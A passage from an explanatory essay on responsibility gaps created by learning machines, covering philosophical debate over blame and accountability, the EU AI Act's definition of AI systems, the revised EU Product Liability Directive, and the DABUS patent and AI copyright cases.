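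Some machines will cause harm even when the decision to release them was reasonable and the precautions were good. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept this, and point out that bridges also sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault. They would require makers to keep the risk of failure as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves too much to technical experts, whose idea of a tolerable risk may differ from the public's. Engineers also have established standards of care for bridges, whereas people are still arguing about what reasonable care would be in AI.

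### Can society simply assign responsibility?

Johnson (2014) argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that a responsibility gap would result from human choices rather than from the complexity of machines. People would have to decide to accept machines that nobody understands or controls, and separately decide to accept that nobody answers for them. For Johnson, accountability is a relationship in which one party owes another an explanation and may face consequences. People create such relationships through laws, professional codes and shared expectations.

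Johnson also reports two arguments against the idea that responsibility always needs control. Santoro and colleagues point out that society already has ways of assigning responsibility without control. Under strict liability, for example, people must answer for damage even if they were not at fault. Nagenborg and colleagues hold that answering for dangerous products is part of an engineer's job.

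These arguments show that society can always find someone to hold responsible, but not that every such choice would be fair. A law could make the parents pay for everything the robot dog does, and Matthias would say that this is the injustice he had in mind. Strict liability for manufacturers is easier to defend, because they profit from the risk, can do most to reduce it, and can spread the cost over all their customers. These reasons support making a manufacturer pay, but they don't show that it is guilty.

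The documents developers publish about how their language models should behave also create expectations of the kind Johnson describes. They partly serve the same purpose as a candle's unwritten instructions, because users can complain that a model has departed from its document even if nobody specified or foresaw the departure.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has run together four different gaps:

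- **Culpability.** Nobody deserves blame for a harm, such as a crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- **Moral accountability.** People cannot explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor relies on a program and cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
- **Public accountability.** Citizens cannot get an explanation of an official decision, perhaps because a private company's software helped to make it.
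- **Active responsibility.** Engineers, managers or users do not recognise a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. A compensation fund can pay the victims of a crash, but it will not help the doctor explain the diagnosis. Software that gives reasons might help the doctor, but explaining a crash afterwards does not show that anyone could have predicted it. The gaps can also arise without a machine that learns, since large bureaucracies have long made it hard to find the person at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore recommend designing the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to human reasons and capacities, which they call "meaningful human control".

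*AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records of what AI agents do, so that investigators can work out afterwards what caused a harm. It aims to address the gaps in culpability and public accountability. Such records should help more with public accountability, because knowing which agent caused a loss, and on whose authority it acted, does not establish that anybody could have foreseen the loss.

### Too few responsible people, or too many?

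Some philosophers think the problem is exaggerated. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap, because he sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can take in new technologies. Peter Königs accepts that gaps may occur but sees little reason to worry about them. In his view, they can arise only when nobody has been careless or malicious. Negligent people remain to blame however autonomous the machine is, so people still have an incentive to take care.

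Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), replies that Königs's position contradicts itself, because an unproblematic responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This argument is hasty, since "gap" may just mean that nobody is to blame. Nobody is to blame for most earthquakes, and nobody considers that a further problem on top of the damage.

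Champagne also argues that negligence cannot be at issue if a machine is truly autonomous, because its actions then have no causal link to its maker. But every genetic algorithm or neural network has such a link, since its makers supplied or chose much of what determines its behaviour. A machine that was autonomous in Champagne's sense would need something like free will, so his argument does not apply to systems that have merely learned.

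John Danaher goes further than Königs and argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome. Some decisions are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and handing them to a machine can spare people the burden of making them. The danger is that people in authority would find it convenient to call many ordinary decisions tragic.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be appalling if he said that the death had nothing to do with him. The driver owes the family an answer, even if he can say only that he took proper care and is terribly sorry. Kiener concludes that a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty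 to guard against harm of that kind.

In Kiener's example of a self-driving car, Carol has written software that speeds up when the road is clear but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, and neither person was careless. Kiener argues that both must answer for it, as must any testers, designers and regulators who contributed.

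The condition about duty keeps the list from growing without limit. The many people whose writing trained a language model contributed to everything it does, but they had no duty to guard against its mistakes. Kiener does not close the gap that Matthias described, because Matthias was concerned with blame. If ten people must answer for a crash but none of them deserves blame, there is still a culpability gap.

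*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an AI agent's behaviour can depend on the developer's instructions, the user's prompt, the model's own output, its tools and other agents, and that none of the people involved has complete control. But people can have duties without complete control. A motorist on an icy road, for example, still has a duty to slow down. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility may become so diffuse that it loses its force. It also describes a case in which there may be nobody left to hold responsible, because people have come to trust a particular AI to settle a certain kind of dispute and continue to rely on it after its owner has died.

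### How EU law defines an AI system

The EU's AI Act applies only to software that fits its definition of an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), two of the main requirements are that the system operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The Act's recitals exclude systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

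These two requirements resemble the two reasons for calling learning systems "not fully automatic", but the first is easy to meet. A system is autonomous enough if it can produce an output that no person manually controls or exactly specifies. A payroll program meets this requirement because nobody types in the final figures, but it fails the second because people wrote all its rules and it infers nothing. A system need not keep learning after release, so a network whose weights no longer change can still be an AI system.

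The guidelines, which are not binding, draw the line in some surprising places:

- Expert systems are AI systems if they reason from encoded knowledge, even though human specialists supplied that knowledge.
- Linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent to data, falls outside the definition when it does no more than basic data processing, even though the data and not a person determine the slope.
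- A chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by a hand-written formula is outside, whereas AlphaZero would be inside.

Samuel's draughts program is hard to place because it searched like the excluded chess program but learned its own weights. Genetic algorithms are also hard to place, since the guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques but "trial-and-error strategies" among the older methods that do not count. The AND neuron formed its own weights, but it is probably too simple to count as AI.

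As written, the test depends on who specified the rules, but in practice the guidelines also require a minimum level of sophistication. The test does not consider whether anyone foresaw or controlled a particular result. The definition only determines which systems the Act can regulate, not who is to blame for what they do, and the Commission expects the vast majority of these systems to face no requirements under the Act.

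### Liability for products that go on learning

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate for damage from defective products, whether or not they were at fault, and counts software as a product. It covers products that enter the market or first come into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing it. In June 2026, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only about a third of them had published draft bills.

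Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release when they judge this. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. This contradicts the legal half of Matthias's conclusion, since the manufacturer's inability to predict the behaviour is no longer an excuse in itself.

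His robot dog can serve as a test. The child's parents would have to prove that the dog was defective, that the child was hurt, and that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity made this excessively difficult, they could instead show that a defect or causal link was likely, and the court would presume it unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. The manufacturer might reply that the dog learned to gallop only after the sale. Normally a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose later, but not if the cause is software still within its control, which includes software it can update.

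The manufacturer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. Showing that it did not foresee the defect itself would not be enough. This defence would be difficult to use here, because Sony's own researchers had published work on AIBO robots that evolved new ways of walking.

The executive in the lift would get nothing under the directive, which covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a business deal lost through waiting. Other laws might still help. If several firms are liable for the same damage, the directive lets the victim claim the whole amount from any one of them, and the firms can then settle the shares among themselves.

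Liability under the directive therefore depends mainly on control, together with the safety people are entitled to expect. Foresight matters only through the narrow defence about scientific knowledge, and whether anyone specified the behaviour is irrelevant. This closes much of the gap in compensation without deciding whether anyone deserves blame.

### Who is the inventor?

A similar question about valuable results arises in patent and copyright law. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler filed patent applications in several countries for a food container and a flashing emergency light. He named his neural-network system, DABUS, as the inventor and said that no person had invented either product.

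In 2022 the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against him because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in December 2023. It also rejected his argument that owning the machine entitled him to the inventions, just as a farmer who owns a tree owns its fruit.

The courts considered only what kind of thing can be an inventor, and assumed Thaler's account of DABUS was correct. Neither decision depended on who specified, foresaw or controlled the inventions. The British judges noted that Thaler had never claimed that he was the inventor and DABUS a sophisticated tool, and that the outcome might have been different if he had.

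In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that treats AI as a tool, comparable to laboratory equipment. It replaced guidance from February 2024, which had applied the test for joint inventors to a person working with an AI system. The Office now says that this test applies only when there is more than one human contributor. For a single person using AI, it uses the traditional test of conception, which requires a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

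Conception concerns what the inventor had in mind, so it is closer to foresight than to control. The difficult case is somebody who sets a goal, runs a search, and first learns of the invention from the output. That person then has a complete idea of the invention, but got it from the machine, and the guidance does not clearly settle whether this is enough for conception. The problem predates language models, since Koza and two colleagues received a US patent in 2005, listing all three as inventors, for industrial controllers they had designed by genetic programming.

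### Who is the author?

Thaler also tried to register copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Late in the case, Thaler argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine. The court refused to consider this argument because he had given it up earlier, so once again the judges did not have to decide how much human control is enough.

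The US Copyright Office had addressed that question in a January 2025 report, which concluded that, with the tools then available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author of the output. One of its examples was a prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The AI system produced such a picture, but it also determined many details the prompt left open, including the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added an unrequested human hand to hold the newspaper.

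People had objected that artists do not control everything either, since Jackson Pollock could not predict where each drop of paint would land. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body. In its view, what matters is how much control a person has, not whether the outcome is predictable.

Rewriting a prompt many times does not change this conclusion, because the system still fills in the details each time. Jason Allen entered at least 624 prompts into Midjourney to make a prize-winning picture, but the Office refused to register it in 2023 after he declined to exclude the parts Midjourney had generated. Picking a favourite from the results is not enough either, so someone who bred pictures with Karl Sims's program would probably not be their author, although Sims could be the author of the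 code.

People can still own what they add. The Office protects a person's own drawing if it remains visible in the output, and also protects a person's creative editing or arrangement of generated material. The day after the report came out, it registered a picture called *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, whose maker had repeatedly selected parts of an image and had an AI system replace them. Protection covers the selection and arrangement of the parts, not the parts themselves.

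British law has a different test. Since 1988 it has allowed copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author, and it treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author, even if that person neither specified nor foresaw anything in the work. Under this rule Thaler might count as the author of *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* in Britain, although the picture has no author in the United States. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government asked whether to abolish the rule, partly because it is unclear how a work without a human author can meet the usual requirement of originality.
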